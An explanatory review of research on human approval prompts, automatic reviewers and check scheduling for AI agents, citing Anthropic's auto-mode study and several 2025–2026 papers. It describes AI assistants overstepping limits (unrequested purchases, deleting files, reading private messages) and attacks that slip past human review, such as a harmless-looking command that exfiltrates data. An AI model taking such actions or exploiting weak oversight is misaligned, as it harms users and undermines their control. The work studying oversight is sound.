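Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

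Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table can be calculated from these totals.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
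| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that auto mode missed, so they were a poor backup for it in this experiment.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17 percent of those that appeared early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

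Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the article that announced auto mode as the default. A company that chooses the test commands could unintentionally choose ones that its own reviewer handles well. This is a reason to be cautious about the 89 percent, but it matters less for the 13.6 percent, because commands that an automatic reviewer catches so reliably have to be fairly obvious.

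### Seven things nobody asked for

In the other experiment, which Yan ran in August 2026, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

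| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed some actions on to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the higher blocking rates didn't come from people refusing everything.

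Standing rules did poorly, which is surprising because people who set limits in advance should be less tempted in the moment. Each participant in that group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the assistant did ask, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (67 percent), compared with 40 percent among people who were asked to approve each action individually.

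Some of that gap arose because participants who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to respond. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything that "never" blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with safety, though Yan's data can't show this.

Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several example actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had answered "never" to an example and was later asked to approve the matching overreach action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. People can change their minds for good reasons, but a "never" rule would have held them to their earlier answer.

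Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The differences were slightly larger among the 94 people from the original sample, so the people added late don't account for the result.

### Why the results differ

In both experiments, a model picked out more of the bad actions than people refused. The figures make the results look further apart than they are, because Anthropic's reviewer blocked the commands it judged dangerous, while the model in Yan's experiment could only allow an action or pass it on to the participant. It passed on ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, and participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time. If the software had refused all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three things the user needed: binning a promotional email, booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

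People refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in one experiment and 59.6 percent of overreach, such as a lounge pass, in the other. The severity of the actions can't explain this gap, because people should have refused the dangerous commands more often. Some approvals of overreach weren't mistakes, because a person can be happy with something they didn't ask for. Among people asked to approve every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 percent of the overreach.

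Session length explains only part of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared. But even the testers who saw it early refused it only about 17 percent of the time.

The wording probably mattered more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and hid the tool's technical name behind an icon. Anthropic's testers had to work out from a command whether the action was dangerous. A developer can usually do that, but it takes longer than reading a sentence, and someone who is skimming may not try.

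Yan also told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts", like supervising a new assistant. They had no other task, whereas Anthropic's testers were interrupted by the prompts while coding. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so a participant who had just refused travel insurance had reason to check the next request carefully. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones, which is much closer to real use.

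Neither group had anything of their own to lose. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a professional might reasonably assume that a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. The 13.6 percent could therefore be too low for people whose own files are at risk. But Yan's participants refused far more often even though they were spending imaginary money, so a lack of stakes doesn't make people approve everything.

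Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. Yan's 59.6 percent is probably too optimistic for everyday use, since few people would keep using an assistant that overstepped in four of every ten actions. A user who meets a rare bad command while doing other work is more like Anthropic's testers.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic studied people working on their own projects by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live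 database, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These users had real files at stake, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so most people using it had presumably chosen it. They may have been more experienced, or may have used it for projects where an agent could do little damage, and either would make auto mode look safer than it is. It could also look riskier than it is, if people switched to it for long, ambitious jobs in which more can go wrong.

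Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety system flags sessions in each mode. Even if the two modes were equally safe, with 24 seriously harmful sessions each, the system would produce the reported rates of 6.3 and 2.4 percent if it flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions. This could happen if, for example, an attempt that auto mode blocked was enough to get a session flagged.

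Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from actions that users' standing rules allowed without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. A deletion allowed by such a rule would count against manual approval even though nobody had approved it. The comparison is a reason to consider auto mode, but it doesn't show how much harm a user would avoid by switching.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

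Developers have long experience of checking each other's work, but many often approve some of a coding agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

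Of the seven types of action in the survey, developers were most likely to approve access to the internet or other outside services without careful review, with 36 percent often doing so. They were least likely to do this for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

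Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A shell command often has no equivalent, and its effects may never appear in the code the developer reviews later.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Probably either people who approve loosely see more go wrong, or another habit explains both, since hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. The result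 gives little support to the idea that warnings and training would solve the problem.

These findings are self-reported, and approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer whose agent works in a sealed-off copy of a project can safely skip reviewing most requests. But developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, also reported approving without close review more often for six of the seven action types.

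### How approval fatigue sets in

Approval fatigue can build up because each harmless prompt gives the user a little more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Reading each prompt takes as long as before but seems less and less worthwhile.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring", the interviewee said. Another read the requests and approved them by hand, and called this exhausting. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

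The 107 survey respondents who answered the detailed questions about permissions could choose several descriptions of their own behaviour.

| What people said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check more carefully when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |
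| Check more carefully when an action writes, deletes or needs higher privileges | 76.6% |

Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher, since people rarely like to admit it. The answers are also not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

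The last row of the table describes a sensible strategy, which is to skim most requests and slow down for the dangerous ones. If it worked well, Anthropic's testers should have caught far more than 13.6 percent. It fails once people stop reading, because they have to notice that a command deletes something before they can decide to read it carefully. Ordinary software could alert them by showing a warning when, for instance, a command would permanently delete files. These warnings would have to stay rare, or people would learn to click through them too.

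Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts in the same time, so they may have been over-represented among those who saw the dangerous command late. That would lower the rate even if no individual became less attentive.

Haste can also lead users to approve requests without much thought, as one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees often did when rushing to finish something. Showing fewer prompts would help users who are worn down by repetition, but a user in a hurry may not read even a single prompt.

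People with approval fatigue still pay attention to some of what an agent does. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve nearly all individual actions but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work, not danger. Still, they show that the same users will read and object when they have something they can judge.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

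Even a rested and careful person can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't reveal the harm. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The user's review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports had both problems.

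The length of an approval prompt is a poor guide to the risk of approving it. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The command `python3 setup.py` is short and looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The Codex prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command for editing files in place. By accepting, a user who only wanted to change one word could have permitted many later edits.

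Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions include a command to fetch model files before running the tests. The command looks harmless, but the program it starts could send the user's data to a stranger. He isn't sure any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person reading the same command would have no better chance of catching it.

These reports can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to harm, because people seldom write publicly about reading a prompt and declining. They do show that approval fatigue isn't the only problem, and that asking less often would not be enough. In the full-disk example, the prompt shows the path `~/Backups/old-phone`, which may not remind the user of the photos. A better prompt would read "Permanently deletes 30 GB, including 2,100 photos", with figures calculated by ordinary software. Salerno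 and colleagues similarly recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action.

Zhong and colleagues go further with YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent act first but keeps its changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, instead of working out what a command would do. The agent can also inspect the effects of its own commands. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still have rejected it in the other three.

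This suits the phone backup well, since the photos would be kept until the user had seen them on a list of deletions. But no file system can undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS also can't recall a sent email. A user who skims prompts may also skim a list of 400 changed files.

### An experiment that would settle it

The open question is how much harm each design lets through when people work on their own files. To answer it, researchers would have to assign consenting users to different designs at random and follow them for a couple of months of normal work. Four groups would cover the main differences between the two experiments:

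- People who see the usual prompts, with the command only.
- People whose prompts also state the command's effects in plain words.
- People with an automatic reviewer that blocks risky actions.
- People with the same reviewer, except that it refers risky actions to them with a reason.

Comparing the groups with and without stated effects would show whether better prompts can make manual approval work. Comparing the two groups with a reviewer would show whether human approval helps once a model has flagged a problem, or whether people mostly approve what the model flagged, as Yan's participants often did.

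Graders should check a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones, without knowing which design each person used. Anyone who switches the prompts off should still count towards their original group, because one effect of prompts is that some people switch them off. The researchers should also count the useful actions each design blocked and measure the time users lost.

The study would have to be large, because serious harm is presumably rare. If it occurred in one session in 1,000 under one design and half as often under another, researchers would need about 47,000 sessions per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because sessions from the same person tend to be similar. Only a company with a popular agent has that many users, so ideally, outside researchers would publish the plan in advance and analyse the company's data themselves.

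A smaller study could measure attention directly by showing people fake requests to approve dangerous actions, which would never run. Anthropic has done this, but the new study would place the fakes among people's real work, with their consent. Showing the fakes at random times would let researchers separate the effects of fatigue from the habits of people who always click quickly. The fakes would have to be rare, perhaps one per person every two weeks, because people read more carefully when they expect a trap.

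## When in a task should the assistant ask?

Each question an assistant asks takes up the user's attention, whether or not it prevents a mistake, so the assistant has to decide when interrupting is worthwhile. For a single action, this depends on how likely the user is to want the action and how much harm it would do if they don't. In a long task, timing also matters, because an early mistake can spoil all the work that builds on it.

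### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz derived a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. He wanted to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier. His example was LookOut, a program that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

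Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if not, and *p* determines how much each counts:

- Acting: *p* × (value of doing a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of doing an unwanted one)
- Doing nothing: *p* × (value of missing a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of rightly holding back)
- Asking: *p* × (value of asking about a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of asking about an unwanted one)

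Plotted against *p*, these are three straight lines, and the assistant should choose the option whose line is highest. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, since the question takes time, but much better if the user doesn't. The line for asking is therefore often highest in the middle, which gives two thresholds. The assistant does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. LookOut's users could change the values or set the two thresholds directly.

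### Worked numbers for a deletion

Suppose a wanted deletion scores 10 points, an unwanted deletion −90, asking −1 and doing nothing 0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the deletion, the expected score for deleting is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.90.

If the user always answers correctly, asking is worth 10*p* − 1, because the user approves every wanted deletion, refuses every unwanted one and is interrupted every time. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.10 and better than acting when *p* is below about 0.99, so it is the best choice for most values of *p*.

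Real users approve some bad actions. If *c* is the share of unwanted deletions the user refuses, asking is worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) − 1, assuming the user approves every wanted deletion. The table sets *c* to 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused; roughly 5 percent, the share they refused late in a session; and 59.6 percent, the share of overreach that people refused in Yan's experiment when they had to approve every action.

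| Cost of an unwanted deletion | Share the user refuses | Do nothing if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Act if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 90 | 59.6% | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| 90 | 13.6% | below 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 90 | 5% | below 0.90 | never | above 0.90 |
| 2 | 100% | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |

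When the user is inattentive, the best choice changes from asking to doing nothing over most of the range, and the case for acting alone becomes only slightly stronger. At a *p* of 0.80, asking a perfect checker gains 7 points, while asking someone who refuses 13.6 percent of unwanted deletions loses 8.6, nearly as much as the 10 lost by deleting without asking. With these values, asking is never the best option if the user catches fewer than one in nine unwanted deletions.

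The last row shows what happens when a mistake is easy to reverse. If the assistant moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, an unwanted move might mean a loss of only 2 points. The assistant should then act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the move. Even this row makes asking look better than it is, because it assumes that the user catches every unwanted move. If the user catches less than 60 percent of them, asking is never the best choice at this level of loss. Adding an undo button can therefore help more than adding a prompt, and it also helps users who don't read prompts.

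A question is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. If this raises the penalty for asking from 1 point to 5, the range in which the assistant should ask a perfect checker shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.94. Horvitz also pointed out that an unwanted action is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task, and that a user in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help. He found that people wanted more time with a long message before they accepted scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer messages. If the user ignored a spoken question, LookOut's animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

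### Doing less when unsure

An assistant can also do less. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. In the full-disk example, the command `rm -r ~/.cache ~/Backups/old-phone` combines a deletion the user almost certainly wants with one they may well not want, and the user can only approve or reject both together. The assistant could clear the cache and ask separately about the backup, or just mention the backup.

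The estimate of *p* is the weakest part of this calculation. LookOut made the same kind of guess repeatedly and could keep learning from what its user did next. An agent has far less evidence when it estimates whether someone wants an old phone backup. Small errors in *p* matter a great deal near the upper threshold. If the agent estimates *p* at 0.995 and deletes the files when the true figure is 0.95, it earns 5 points on average, but asking a perfect checker would have earned 8.5. Ordinary software can often establish whether an action is reversible, so designers can rely on that part of the calculation more than on a guess about what the user wants.

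### Ask about the goal before doing the work

Horvitz's rule treats each action separately, which works less well for an agent that takes dozens of them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Many of those actions might have been unnecessary if the agent had understood the request.

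Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful during a task in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from the task's instructions, then supplied it after the agent had used a set share of the actions the task normally takes. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks with software tools.

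| When the agent learned the missing information | The goal was unclear | The data source was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal helped almost as much after 10 percent of the work as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the time 30 percent was done. Information about the data source helped for a little longer, although the rise from 33 to 36 percent halfway through the work is too small to rely on.

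In Gulati and colleagues' coding tasks, learning the goal 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 percent, perhaps because an agent can revise code without starting again. This contradicts their conclusion that an answer after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, it made no clear difference when the agents learned the goal, and they mostly failed even with full instructions. The safest conclusion is that early answers are better when the first few actions commit the agent to an approach.

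The agents in the study did not ask early when they had the choice. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of its 100 sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of 100, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

An agent that asks before doing anything may ask for something it could have found by looking. If a disk is full, for example, it makes sense for the agent to measure the folders first, which changes nothing, and then ask whether they hold anything irreplaceable before choosing what to delete.

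### How to space checks in a long task

Even an agent that understands the goal makes mistakes along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents through tasks such as booking a hotel and editing a photograph. They mostly followed the same cycle:

1. *Confirm.* The person compares the result with what they wanted.
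2. *Diagnose.* If it looks wrong, they go through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the first error.
3. *Correct.* They tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redo.* The agent repeats the work from there onwards.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. One complained that the agent had wasted its time on something far from the intended result. Another would rather do the task alone than check every step.

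Zhou and colleagues modelled this cycle to find where checks should go to minimise the total time. Each step has some chance of going right, and everything after the first error counts as wrong. For any gap between two checks, the model adds the time for the check itself, the expected time for the rest of the task, and the time to find, correct and redo the first wrong step, weighted by the chance of the first error occurring at each step. The calculation starts from the end, where a check is compulsory, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier step.

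The table compares two schedules for a 12-step task. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 and repeating one step takes 10, the times Zhou and colleagues used to simulate image editing. The comparison leaves out the time to explain the correction, which is the same for both schedules.

| What happens | One check at the end | Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
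| One error, in step 2 | 136 seconds | 76 seconds |

If an agent makes an error in step 2 of a 12-step task, it has to repeat 11 steps when the only check is at the end, but only steps 2 to 4 when there are three checks and the first comes after step 4. The two extra checks waste 20 seconds if nothing goes wrong, but that happens only about a third of the time if each step has a 91 percent chance of success.

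### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end.

The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred them, and most said the checks did not disrupt their work. Each check also took 38 percent less time because people had fewer steps to think about at once.

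Nearly all of the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent made an error early in the task. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29 percent for early errors and about 2 percent for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent for late errors.

The saving in everyday use is probably smaller than this average, because the agent made an error in every pair of tasks that the researchers compared. At the success rates they assumed, it should have completed about a third of the tasks without an error, and on those the extra checks would only have added time. However, when every step is equally reliable, the first error is more likely to come early than late, which is a reason to check along the way.

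The comparison also doesn't show that people need a sophisticated schedule, because no participants tried evenly spaced checks or a check after every step. In the researchers' simulations, randomly placed checks did almost as well as the model's schedule when the average number of checks was right. A designer without good estimates for each step could probably get most of the benefit from a sensible number of evenly spaced checks.

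### More reliable agents need fewer checks, with exceptions

The best spacing between checks depends heavily on how often the agent gets a step right. For a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70 percent of the time or less. The number fell quickly above 80 percent, and at 99 percent one check at the end was enough. If only a few steps were unreliable, the checks clustered around them. Checks were also further apart when they took longer, and when it was quicker to find errors or redo the work.

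People seem to supervise an agent less closely as they grow more confident in it. Salerno and colleagues found this tendency among software practitioners, though 30.8 percent of their survey respondents still reviewed changes step by step. But this confidence can be misplaced. Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered shopping a trivial task that needed few checks, even though agents often failed at it.

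A single check at the end of a task is safe only if the user can fix any errors it reveals. At 99 percent reliability per step, a 16-step task still has about a 15 percent chance of containing an error. That risk is acceptable in the model because errors are measured only by the time needed to redo work, but redoing work can't restore a deleted photograph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model require checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

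*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control", so an agent has to ask before it acts.

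The model also assumes that the user notices every error at a check and then treats all earlier steps as correct. In 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, people missed an error. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a detailed list of an agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. If a user wrongly approves step 4, later checks may not lead them back to it.

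### Approving a plan or approving each step

Plan approval puts one large check before the work begins. According to figures from Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests. This difference does not show that people catch more errors with plan approval than with step approval.

One difficulty is that a plan covers many actions. If a task involves 16 requests and the user has an independent 3 percent chance of refusing each one, the user will refuse at least one request in 39 percent of tasks. The two kinds of approval could then have the same rejection rate per task.

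Developers may also reject a plan that contains no error. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers drafting plans together with their agents before the work starts, so a rejection may just be part of the drafting. And people who ask for a plan may be those who most want to change it.

As with the 97 percent approval rate, the important measure is the share of bad proposals that people refuse. Suppose users see 100 plans, 10 of which contain a serious error, and reject 39, including 4 of the bad ones. They also see 1,000 single requests, 10 of which are harmful, and refuse 30, including 6 of the harmful ones. They reject plans 13 times as often as single requests, yet they catch 40 percent of the bad plans and 60 percent of the harmful requests. With other numbers, plan review could catch the larger share.

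*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured whether people's changes improved the result. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent to do six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model. Three tasks came with a good plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

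| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
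| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but the average quality of the plans fell. Editing improved the flawed plan for exchanging currency and made all three good plans worse. The number of edits was therefore a misleading sign of careful supervision. In each group, roughly three-quarters or more of the participants trusted the flawed plans to produce the right outcome.

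He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps helps more consistently than involving them in the plan, but their evidence is weak. When people could not edit the plan, step approval raised the success rate only for the trip to Japan, and the rate was slightly lower for four other tasks. People could introduce errors at this stage too, by replacing a correct action with a wrong one.

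The two tasks with the clearest improvements are more informative than the averages, because each contained an error that people could fix at only one stage. The flawed currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Once people were approving steps, they could no longer add the missing step. The plan for Japan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake nobody could have seen in the plan.

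The experiment probably exaggerates some of these problems. The rule of one action per step was a feature of the test system, and participants had to learn it from a tutorial. A newer model would presumably write fewer flawed plans. Careless editing would then be a bigger risk relative to the benefit of editing, since more of the plans people changed would already have been good.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee a correct result. The agent still produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases with a high-quality final plan, and in nearly half of those 235 it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. A user asked to approve a plan to "remove temporary files and old backups" can object to removing the backups. But if the plan is only to "remove temporary files" and the agent then enters the wrong folder, the user can't see the mistake until the command is written.

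## Do people understand and control work they did not do?

A user can approve every step of a disk cleanup and still not know afterwards what the assistant deleted. Approving or rejecting steps gives people some control over the work, but it may not teach them much about it. In studies comparing assistants that do a whole task with assistants that leave most of it to the user, people felt they had lost control when the automatic assistant kept failing. Even when it worked well, they understood the result less than people who had done the work themselves.

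### Two copilots for spreadsheets and design

In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people two copilots to use in Google Sheets and Figma, a program for designing user interfaces. The automatic copilot tried to do the whole task from a typed request. The guided copilot gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the right buttons, and offered to carry out only trivial steps, such as sorting a column. Users decided when to run these steps and could first correct the details the copilot had taken from their request.

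Every participant used both copilots in both programs. One task was to chart the sales of the top five products by region, and another was to design a web page with a login section and a product display. None of them had used Figma before.

| | Sheets, automatic | Sheets, guided | Figma, automatic | Figma, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the task completed | 35.0% | 88.5% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
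| Accuracy within the completed part | 12.0% | 82.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| People who finished the whole task | 0 | 11 | 0 | 6 |

People made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the automatic copilot and 89 with the guided one. About three-quarters of the 192 involved undoing the copilot's mistakes. With the guided copilot, only 15 percent of attempts corrected the automation, and more than half customised the result, for example by resizing a shape. Most people also felt more in control with the guided copilot (18 of 20 in Sheets and 16 of 20 in Figma). This feeling matched the control they exercised, since they spent more of their effort shaping the result and less on repairs.

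Six people preferred full automation. They were mostly men who worked in computer science and were comfortable fixing a template the copilot had produced. One said that as a professional they didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and just wanted the work done. A participant over 55 also preferred automation because they had little patience for experimenting.

The completion figures are weak evidence about today's agents, because the automatic copilot performed poorly. It tried to match each request to a ready-made function and could fail when a request combined several steps. In one case it coloured an entire sheet instead of the quantities above 40 in one column. Khurana and colleagues wanted its errors to resemble those of real products at the time, but its best result in Sheets (50 percent) was below the guided copilot's worst (70 percent). An agent that checks its own work and tries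 again would avoid many of these errors.

The accuracy score also favoured guidance. It measured whether people found and applied the right features of the software, which someone who delegates the task may never need to do. The guided copilot both automated less and explained more, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

### An agent that worked better than the copilot

Separating the effects of automation from the effects of failure requires an agent that succeeds. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot worked on programming problems with it and with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself. They solved 60 percent of the tasks with OpenHands and 25 percent with Copilot. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their time with OpenHands, compared with 25.1 with Copilot.

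Fifty-five percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this preference fell just short of statistical significance. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another hadn't expected it to create ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. They could object only after the agent had done the work. None of the students had used a coding agent before, so some of their confusion might have passed with practice.

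Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, found a similar change of role among 24 developers working on existing code. When the developers used Copilot's agent mode instead of its question-and-answer mode, they shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising. The average completion time fell by 61.7 percent, but the code was not significantly more correct.

Chen and colleagues asked people how well they understood the output but did not test their understanding. One student said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. If this is common, users could understand a more reliable assistant's work less well because they would have fewer mistakes to investigate.

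### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did test understanding. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web game like tic-tac-toe. Each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and wins by filling a row or column.

The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's code directly, showed each change as a diff that the student could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write the program or adapt the snippets by hand.

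Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Students then took a surprise quiz of up to 12 questions about their own programs. They could not look at their code during the quiz, except for pieces included in some questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
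| What is this piece of your code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

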